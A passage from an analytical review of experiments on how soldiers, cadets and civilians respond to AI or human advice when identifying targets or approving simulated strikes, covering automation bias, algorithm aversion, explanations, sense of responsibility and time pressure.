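Dhami and colleagues tested 62 Dutch military analysts, and most did not show confirmation bias. They did not rely only on supportive evidence, and they responded to differences in how credible the evidence was. The sample was larger than either half of the Iowa experiment, and the result should make people cautious about treating the bias as a fixed trait of military analysts.

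The Dutch result contradicts Tolcott's less than it might seem to. Tasks like the one the Dutch analysts did show people all the evidence at once, already marked as fitting or not fitting, which leaves little room for biased search or interpretation. People also have no first estimate to defend as new reports arrive. The Dutch analysts may be good at combining evidence that someone has already sorted, but they might still give too little weight to a late report that contradicted a theory they had held all day.

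### AI advice and current software

None of these experiments used Maven or comparable targeting software. The Army analysts worked before such programs existed, the Iowa participants received their evidence by email, and the Patriot simulators reproduced that weapon's console. No published experiment appears to have given military analysts both evidence that arrived over time and advice from a current AI system.

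The experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closest to testing military judgement. Participants, including people at the US Military Academy, classified aircraft by their wings and tails and then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. This tests whether people change a first judgement after advice, but not how they weigh a series of reports, because each aircraft came with a single recommendation.

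Recent studies of AI and confirmation bias have used civilians, and their results are mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, also from 2026, in which AI use may have heightened the bias in a classic puzzle. People see a sequence such as 2-4-6 and try to discover its rule by proposing other sequences. They tend to propose ones that fit their first guess, such as "numbers that go up by two", and so never learn that any rising numbers would do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* concludes that its own evidence should ease worries about AI systems that tell people what they want to hear. Neither result is strong evidence about a program that labels trucks, because such a program does not adapt its label to please the analyst.

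The older experiments also differ from current targeting in where the first hypothesis comes from. Tolcott's analysts picked a route themselves and then defended it, whereas targeting software often proposes the first hypothesis, and the analyst may never have believed another. People might give up a machine's guess more readily than their own because they have no pride invested in it, or they might hold on to it longer if they assume the software has already accounted for the contrary evidence.

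## Experiments on changing a target identification after AI advice

Researchers can test how readily people give up their own judgement with a task much simpler than a stream of battlefield reports. A person identifies a target, sees advice from an AI system, and then keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design, with the person as the judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them had people decide in steps.

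An analyst's second answer can show the software's influence only when the advice contradicts the first answer. If an analyst calls a truck a launcher and the software agrees, the second answer shows nothing about that influence, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. When the analyst and the software disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right. An analyst who was right can keep the answer or switch to the wrong one, which is an error of commission. An analyst who was wrong can accept the correction or refuse it, which is a form of algorithm aversion. Raees and Papangelis found no agreed way of scoring these outcomes, and the military experiments score them differently.

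### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) presented the task as a series of drone missions. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, got a robot's opinion, then answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they fired a missile or withdrew.

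The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they showed them images of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at anyone was not a safe choice.

The robot introduced itself as able to process such images, but fallible. In fact, it did not process them, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials, whether or not that answer was correct. Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with undergraduates in a laboratory and then with a broader group of Americans online.

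| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on force reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

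A reversed decision on force means that someone fired after first identifying civilians, or withdrew after first identifying enemies.

The fall in laboratory accuracy from 72.1% to 53.8% applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half of the trials, almost everyone kept their first answer, so accuracy over the whole laboratory experiment fell by about nine points.

The design also meant that the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with a participant. If a participant is right 72% of the time and the robot contradicts answers at random, 72% of the contradictions are wrong. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* acknowledges a similar limit in its experiment, in which the AI always recommended the answer the participant had not chosen. The accuracy of the advice depended on the participant's answers, so the results could not show how people respond to a more or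 less accurate AI system.

People could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. The laboratory percentages imply that, when the robot disagreed, participants reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The online percentages imply that people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones (70% against 62%), but the researchers' statistical model found that they reversed wrong answers more often. Both could be true if people's first answers happened to be unusually accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed.

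"Overtrust" fairly describes the outcome, but it is less clear that it describes the participants' reasoning. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not learn from its mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty. But a robot that was right nine times out of ten would have disagreed with the average laboratory participant in about four of the 12 trials, if their errors were unrelated. This robot disagreed in six, and such a small difference would have been hard to notice.

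Laboratory participants who kept their identification when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, while those who switched to the robot's answer had started at 49. After switching, their average confidence was 48. They had accepted the robot's answer without becoming more confident that it was right, and a log of their final choices would not record that doubt.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. An approval interface is much closer to the text box, so removing a program's humanlike features would probably not reduce its influence much.

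People were more willing to change an identification from "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. They therefore resisted advice to kill more than advice to spare, even in a simulation where sparing enemies supposedly led to deaths.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The task depended on matching shapes rather than on memory. Participants identified the aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to identify it from a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be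 completely hidden.

The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomly varied whether the advice was right. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer, so the experiment did not measure how often people would have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

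Participants changed their answers in 23% of all rounds with advice, whereas the 58.3% in Holbrook's laboratory counts only rounds in which the advice disagreed with the first answer. Such disagreements should have made up about half of the rounds behind the 23% figure. If participants changed their answers only after disagreements, the figure comparable to Holbrook's would be about 46%.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how experience with AI affects people's willingness to follow it. They combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. People with the least background had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge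 trust it too much, and people who know more use it about as much as they should.

The curve is good evidence of how willing people were to switch, but weaker evidence of how often they made mistakes. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, a group that switched 25% of the time did not necessarily make more mistakes than one that switched 16% of the time. Switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, are better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of those switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

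Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Many were probably close to guessing even before the time limits began. Random advice cannot make guesses less accurate on average. Following bad advice while guessing is a different failure from that of an officer who can see a ladder on the roof of a grain lorry and still accepts the label "launcher".

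### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors using only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI algorithm.

The results are easy to misread because the percentages have different denominators. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on another task, participants were more likely to override wrong advice (about 39% of the time) than right advice (about 28%). As shares of all trials, however, overrides of wrong advice were 9.7% and overrides of right advice were 20.8%. The order reverses because the AI was right in three-quarters of the trials, so there was more right advice to override.

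| Outcome | Civilians | Cadets | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Followed wrong advice, model estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% | All easier rounds with AI advice |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour, but the model estimates are about twice as high because about half of the advice was wrong. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets made fewer than half as many errors of commission as the civilians.

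The real gap between the civilians and the cadets may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. They scored 77% during practice, and the civilians scored 52%. If each group was right as often in the easier rounds, then when the AI contradicted a right answer, the civilians changed it about 35% of the time and the cadets about 11%.

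The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, although Kahn and colleagues had expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

That conclusion depends on a doubtful measure. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their counts suggest that they included every case with AI advice. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 45% of rounds, there should have been about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The table in the paper has 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is about 519 and the count is 516.

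If half of that advice was right, the civilians' 718 "rejections" amount to about 90% of the correct advice. People would have to be extraordinarily stubborn to refuse that much of it, so the count more likely includes people who were already right and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Since the cadets were probably right more often before seeing the advice, there could be a real difference in aversion despite the similar percentages.

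The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act on something the adviser had missed.

**Testing labels.** The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%). The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but the description in this experiment was unrelated to how often the adviser was right, so relying on it did not make cadets more accurate.

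Both groups changed their answers about as often after human advice as after AI advice. Civilians changed 12.1% of their answers after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, and cadets changed 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. At least some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone. Holbrook's experiments had no human adviser, so they did not test whether people would have deferred to a person as often as to the robot.

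### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is stronger than the evidence supports, because the researchers did not train one group of cadets and compare it with an untrained group. In the article, Horowitz says more cautiously that the results suggest such training "could be effective".

The cadets and civilians differed in many other ways. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, before many people had used a chatbot. They came from nine countries, and 43% were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. More of the cadets had studied science or engineering, and they scored almost twice as high on knowledge of AI. The cadets had also volunteered. The course director emailed 529 of them to offer a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey.

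Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in years matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the first answer but less convincing for the second, which depends on what people expect from an AI system. Those expectations may have changed a lot between 2022 and 2025.

The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the model adjusted for AI background, which had no significant effect itself. Greater AI background might still explain the gap, because the model assumed a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 survey.

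Attitudes to AI might explain some of the difference between civilians and cadets. Civilians who agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by seven points. An adviser that was right half the time would reduce accuracy less among people who expected less of it. The same scepticism could reduce accuracy when the software was right 95% of the time, but this experiment did not test that.

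West Point's teaching may be responsible, but Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets are also students, and most have never reviewed a real target.

### Why the results are so far apart

The best common measure is how often people give up a right answer when an AI system wrongly contradicts it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison from ten datasets on civilian tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People kept their right answers in 80% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

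| People | Right answers given up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook's laboratory participants | About 53% | Calculated from published percentages |
| Civilians identifying aircraft | About 35% | Model estimate, adjusted using practice scores |
| Participants in Berger's ten datasets | 20% | Reported |
| Cadets identifying aircraft | About 11% | Model estimate, adjusted using practice scores |

The calculated figures are rough, but the difference between Holbrook's participants and the cadets is too large to dismiss as rounding.

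Uncertainty probably explains part of why people change their identifications after AI advice. Holbrook's team chose pictures that would leave people unsure, and those who doubted their answers changed them more often. In the aircraft survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

People's beliefs about the adviser matter too. On average, Holbrook's online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Deferring to a partner who seems more capable is sensible, and goes wrong only if that impression is false. In the aircraft task, about half of the advice came with a warning that the adviser was still being tested. But the warning had almost no effect on the civilians, so it can't explain why they deferred less than Holbrook's participants.

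The two tasks also gave people different chances to check their answers. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had flashed past, while people in the easier aircraft rounds could compare shapes with a guide. However, after AI advice, participants in the 2022 survey changed their answers only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. This suggests that being able to check made only a small difference, perhaps because so many participants were poor at the task anyway. The harder rounds also don't isolate the effect of deadlines, since the researchers varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see.

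An officer reviewing the truck would fall between these situations. The picture stays on the screen, and the officer may have time to look for the ladder. But no picture can settle some questions, such as what is inside the truck. On those questions, the officer may depend on the software as much as Holbrook's participants depended on the robot.

None of these participants used anything like a real targeting program, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military procedures. Other researchers have tested Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real one, according to an abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*.

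The most important difference from a real screen may be that everyone in these experiments answered before seeing the advice. The aircraft survey also reminded people of that answer before they made their final choice. In Maven, the software's box is on the screen from the start. Answering first is a kind of cognitive forcing function, so these experiments could underestimate how often people would accept a wrong label in Maven. But answering first did not protect Holbrook's participants much, since they still reversed most of their answers. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating the aircraft task and showing half of the participants the AI's identification together with the picture.

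## Simulated strike decisions by soldiers and cadets

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026 and reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and participants saw its recommendation before making any decision of their own. They showed algorithm aversion, not the automation bias that many writers on military AI expect.

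### Strikes recommended by software and by analysts

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description that predates the results, describes participants judging simulated strikes based on intelligence about the target from either AI or human analysts. For the truck beside the warehouse, one officer would read that software had identified a rocket launcher, and another would read that an analyst had. If everything else on the screen is the same and the two groups approve strikes at different rates, the source must be the reason.

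Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Lawyers and ethicists often assume that officers will defer to software and end up approving strikes without real scrutiny. Shereshevsky objects that they frequently offer no evidence for this and overlook research in which people distrust machines when the stakes are high.

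This result makes it hard to argue that soldiers generally trust a recommendation more because a computer produced it. Cadets identifying aircraft had followed AI and human advisers about equally often, so the distrust may depend on the prospect of killing someone. However, the two groups also differed in many other ways.

A gap between two approval rates can't show whether the participants were wrong to be wary of software, as the term "algorithm aversion" implies they were. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 strikes when analysts recommend them, and 45 when software recommends the same 100. The gap is 15 points however many of the strikes are sound. If 90 are sound, the officers advised by software reject at least 45 sound ones, and their wariness does harm. If only 30 are sound, they approve at least 15 bad ones, so they are too trusting, though less so than the officers advised by analysts.

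The result for high collateral damage is ambiguous in the same way. The law forbids strikes whose expected harm to civilians is excessive, so officers should become more reluctant as that harm rises. This doesn't explain why they would accept the harm when relying on an analyst but not when relying on software. One possible reason is that an officer can ask an analyst how they know, and the analyst will be held accountable for a mistake.

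### Showing the evidence behind a recommendation

If officers distrust software because they cannot question it, showing them its evidence should help. Features that show why a system reached its result are called explainable AI. In the second experiment, participants saw three pieces of source data with each strike scenario, according to a reader's summary of the article on Schneier's blog. For the truck, these might be a thermal image, an intercepted call and a record of its recent trips.

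The preference for human analysts shrank when participants had this information. The article's abstract reports less aversion and "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. Shereshevsky goes further in an essay, writing that the extra detail eliminated the gap. That claim needs stronger evidence, because a gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist.

The gap could have closed because officers approved more of the software's strikes or because they approved fewer of the analysts'. Approving more of the software's strikes is an improvement only if the software is usually right, and an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. An officer shown three items that support the label "launcher" still doesn't know about the grain deliveries. Another reader of Schneier's blog asks how an analyst could tell whether an AI system had withheld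 some of its inputs, which a list of supporting evidence wouldn't reveal.

The reader's summary suggests that the first experiment had no source data and the second had it throughout. If so, the estimated effect of the explanations comes from comparing the two experiments, and differences between the two groups of soldiers could account for part of it.

According to the same summary, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative political views. Vengefulness is irrelevant to whether a truck is a launcher, and a better display of sources seems unlikely to remove it.

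### Whether the design could detect uncritical approval

*Black Box Warfare* cites reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. A reader of Schneier's blog finds this hard to reconcile with aversion to the software, but both could be true. A soldier who distrusts the software may still approve its fiftieth target of the day at a glance because there is no time to check it.

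An experiment to detect uncritical approval would need to plant known errors among more targets than people could properly check. The abstract, Shereshevsky's essay and the project description mention neither planted errors nor such a workload. They describe a comparison between intelligence from software and from analysts, which could easily miss uncritical approval. If overworked officers approved 95 of every 100 strikes regardless of the source, there would be no gap between software and analysts, which is also what Shereshevsky reports for participants who saw more detail. That result could therefore come from careful reading or from no reading at all.

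A simulated decision also lacks some of the pressures of a real one, such as a commander waiting for the answer or a launcher that will fire if the officer takes too long. The participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful, as accountability did in the flight simulations that Cummings cites.

The finding of "no evidence of automation bias" is convincing evidence against one version of the theory, that soldiers defer to software because they think computers know best. It leaves open another version, that soldiers stop checking when the queue is long, which could happen even if they didn't trust the software at all.

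Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and wants more research on the conditions that raise or lower reliance on AI. Workload is an obvious condition to test. Researchers could give half the participants a target every ten minutes and the other half one every minute, with the same wrong recommendations mixed in. If the faster group caught as many wrong recommendations as the slower group, there would be much less reason to worry about rubber-stamping.

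Even a lasting aversion might do little to limit the number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If officers approved the software's targets at half the rate of the analysts', they would still approve about 90 times as many in a year.

### Labels on a video feed

A set of Australian experiments did include wrong labels. Researchers from the University of New South Wales filmed every scene with role players, so they knew what each person was holding. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner who operated a remote-controlled weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues. The cadets had orders to fire only after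 positively identifying hostile intent.

Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In half of them, a stranger in military or civilian clothing approached one of the colleagues and took out either a rifle or a camera. In the rest, a man or a woman walked past and took out a gun or a phone. The cadet could aim with a mouse and click to shoot, or let the clip run out. Shooting was the right decision if the person had a weapon.

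Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong labels, and others had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that marks objects on a screen. They were on the screen before the cadet had decided anything, so the study comes close to the comparison that the aircraft experiments lacked.

The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels made no difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets.

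| Label | Right decisions, clear video | Right decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The paper presents these figures as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average to the totals for all clips, so they probably cover both kinds of clip. Labelling had no statistically significant effects. An earlier pilot study by the team had suggested that labels had some influence, but these experiments did not confirm this.

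In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it. Soldiers may sometimes ignore it. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer the evidence of their own eyes to information from an unfamiliar program, even when they think the program is probably right.

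The experiments were too small to rule out a meaningful effect, though. If the clear clips were split equally among the three kinds of label, a rough calculation puts the true benefit of a correct label over a wrong one between minus 5 and plus 11 percentage points. For the blurred clips, the range is about minus 15 to plus 9. An effect of 8 or 9 points would matter a great deal in a real targeting cell.

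The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and when a label appeared, it seems to have been wrong about half the time, making it no more informative than a coin toss. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI system after its first mistake, and such low reliance was appropriate for a system this inaccurate. The experiments don't show how the same cadets would respond to software that was right 95% of the time, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using labels that are 80% reliable in future. Some cadets also found the clips too slow to create urgency, so the experiments, like *Black Box Warfare*, provide little evidence about decisions made in a hurry.

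The cadets' own judgment of the video was not very reliable either. According to the researchers' statistical model, when the label was wrong and the video was clear, cadets had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if a person in military clothing held a rifle. The chance fell to 32% if the same person held a camera, so about two-thirds of cadets would have shot that person. In blurred video, about four-fifths would have. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape.

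The model's published coefficients imply that, in clear video, a correct label would have raised the chance of a right decision here only from 32% to about 35%, although this is where it should have been most useful. That estimate is uncertain because the model assumes that labels work the same way in every clip, so it could miss a benefit specific to the camera.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless see a tendency to hesitate before shooting. They report that, in clear video, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. This is hard to reconcile with the camera result. The percentages make more sense if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right and 68.9% is the share of decisions to shoot that were right. On that reading, the cadets were too quick to shoot, firing in about 68% of the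 clear clips when only half called for it. Most of them remained confident even when they were wrong.

The cadets' reports about the labels don't match their decisions, so feeling confused by a label is evidently different from acting on it. In blurred video, cadets said that a wrong label had affected them negatively 45.2% of the time, and that a correct one had affected them positively 37.7% of the time.

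### Sense of agency and responsibility

AI advice may influence cadets more when they judge how many civilian deaths a strike would justify than when they can check the answer on screen, such as whether someone is holding a camera. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had Belgian military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack. In the moral trials, the cadets had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. Two other kinds of trial involved no such conflict.

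The cadets completed one block of trials without AI support, one with an aggressive AI system and one with a conservative system. The systems' input influenced the cadets' decisions in the moral trials. These trials were dilemmas, so a changed decision was not necessarily an error, and the result cannot be scored as automation bias the way a wrong aircraft identification can.

Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own action. People usually have this feeling when they flip a switch and see a light come on, but they don't have it when someone else pushes their hand onto the switch. Sense of agency matters for targeting because a weak one could be part of Cummings's moral buffer.

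Researchers can measure people's sense of agency explicitly by asking how much control or responsibility they felt. The answers are easy to interpret, but people may say what makes them look good. An implicit measure instead asks people to estimate the delay between pressing a key and an event that follows a fraction of a second later. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something made their finger move, an effect called intentional binding. If the real delay is 500 milliseconds, an average estimate of 350 milliseconds in one condition and 420 in another would suggest a stronger sense of agency in the first.

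On the implicit measure, the cadets' sense of agency was higher in the moral trials than in the others. On the explicit measure, they reported less responsibility when working with either AI system than when working alone. These results are compatible because the first compares hard decisions with easy ones, while the second compares working with AI and working without it. A cadet could feel strongly involved in every hard decision and still think that an adviser shares the responsibility.

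Each result has a plausible explanation. When hitting the enemy does not conflict with sparing civilians, the right answer is obvious and pressing the key is almost automatic. A dilemma makes the cadet choose deliberately and pay more attention to what follows, which could strengthen the link between the action and its result. Responsibility is more of a judgement about who deserves credit or blame, and people naturally divide these when someone or something else has contributed. They might do the same with a human adviser, but the experiment did not test this because it compared AI support only with no support.

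The implicit measure may also partly reflect a belief about causes rather than a feeling of control. In 2012, the psychologist Marc Buehner found that people perceive a shortened delay even when they watch a machine press the button. Cadets might therefore have judged the delays differently in the moral trials because the consequences held their attention, not because they felt more control over them.

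The drop in stated responsibility supports one step of Cummings's argument, that responsibility seems to pass to the computer. The study did not test the next step, that people who feel less responsible take less care. That would require trials with a right answer, so that researchers could check whether the cadets who felt least responsible also made the most mistakes.

### Three months with a robot or human adviser

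In most experiments on AI advice, people meet the adviser a few minutes before the test. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months. As part of a course in military strategy, the cadets ran simulated command-and-control exercises in which the assistant gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 randomly chosen cadets and a person for the other 21.

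The cadets then faced a dilemma about a war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. They first chose without advice. Next, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

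| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 21 | 41 |
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 10 (48%) | 20 (49%) |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 10 (100%) | 18 (90%) |

Of the 62 cadets, 30 (48%) changed their choice after the first advice, and 93% of those changed it again after the second. Just over half of the 30 ended up back at their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one had, and only one finished with a choice that protected them less.

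No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because the researchers kept asking. But repeated asking would probably have produced changes in both directions, and all 34 cadets who changed their choice after receiving advice a second time moved towards protecting civilians, as the adviser recommended.

The order of the advice is a more serious problem. Every cadet heard the case for minimising total deaths first and the case for civilians second. The second piece of advice was also closer to what most of them had first chosen. The cadets may have swung back so strongly because they followed whatever they had heard last, like the Patriot officers who gave most weight to the latest evidence. They may also have used the second recommendation as permission to return to their own view. One cadet explained, "This was my original answer." Giving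 half of the cadets the advice in the opposite order would have helped separate these possibilities.

The observed rates for robot and human advisers were 49% and 48%, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

Cadets advised by a robot often said they distrusted its morals. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Yet the robot's advice seems to have persuaded about as many cadets as the human's did. Few cadets in either group said they were just following the adviser. When they changed a decision, they usually gave their own reason, such as the lower number of deaths, which the adviser had also given. Asking officers whether the software influenced them may therefore miss much of its influence. The Australian cadets, by contrast, reported effects that did not show up in their decisions.

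The task differs greatly from approving a strike. The cadets chose among outcomes involving millions of deaths, which a target board does not do, and the advice concerned what to value rather than facts such as whether a truck was a launcher. The type of advice might explain why these cadets treated a robot much like a person when the soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* did not. An officer can agree that fewer deaths are better no matter who says it, but has to trust the source of a claim about what is inside a building. Familiarity is another possible explanation, because these cadets had relied on their robot for a whole term. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it had no group of cadets who first met the robot on the day of the dilemma.

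## What time pressure does to approval

Most of the experiments with soldiers and cadets gave them little reason to hurry. In real targeting, a reviewer may have to decide before a truck drives away, or may have forty other records waiting. People call both time pressure, but they affect the reviewer differently, and the usual ways of measuring them are easy to confuse.

### Deadlines, queues, clicks and checks

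A deadline limits the time for a single decision, while a queue limits the total time for all of them. If the truck beside the warehouse starts raising launch tubes, the officer may have a minute to decide, however doubtful the label looks. An officer with a queue of 40 targets and two hours has an average of three minutes for each, but can spend 20 minutes on a doubtful one and still have about two and a half minutes for each of the others. This flexibility helps only if the officer can tell which targets need the extra time.

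Software can easily record how long a target was open before the officer clicked, but not how long anyone spent checking the evidence. Suppose an officer spends half an hour reviewing the truck's movements with two analysts, then opens the record and approves the strike in four seconds. Another officer opens the record, takes a ten-minute phone call and approves the strike without looking at the picture. Going by the log, the second officer would seem far more careful. Reports that officers in Gaza approved some targets in 20 seconds therefore don't show how much checking came before.

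Earlier work counts as a check only if it could have exposed the mistake. Spending two days measuring a truck's coordinates, for example, would not reveal that it carries grain.

### How hurrying lowers accuracy

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a 1988 experiment in which radiologists saw an X-ray image for a quarter of a second. They detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones, compared with 98% and 74% when they had unlimited time. The time limit lowered detection by 28 percentage points for the obvious cancers and 44 for the subtle ones. If the same holds for targets, a unit that tests its reviewers on easy labels will underestimate how many more mistakes they make under a deadline.

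Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, list three common ways of coping with a short deadline. People work faster, concentrate on the information they consider most important, or leave some of it out. An officer in a hurry might read the whole file on the truck quickly, or study the picture and skim the rest. Either way, the officer might still notice the grain deliveries, but an officer who never opens the record of the truck's trips will miss them.

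A deadline can make people rely more on recommendations, or it can just make them worse at telling sound recommendations from unsound ones. The hypothetical figures below show how to distinguish these two effects in an experiment where half of the recommended strikes are sound.

| | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | All strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
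| Deadline increases reliance | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Deadline only lowers accuracy | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Deadline makes people refuse more | 75% | 25% | 50% |

In the third row, officers approved 50% of the mistaken strikes, up from 40%, but they also rejected more of the sound ones, so they were not following the software any more than before. A researcher who counted only the mistaken strikes might call the increase automation bias.

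Under a veto arrangement, an officer who runs out of time has also let the strike go ahead.

### Experiments with missiles and ships

Cummings worked on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, a task in which fuel runs down while the controller decides. One display showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for impact and remaining fuel. The other helped the controller choose which missile to redirect. Tests of a simple version of the decision aid found a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance. But comparing levels of automation cannot show how much of the bias came from time pressure.

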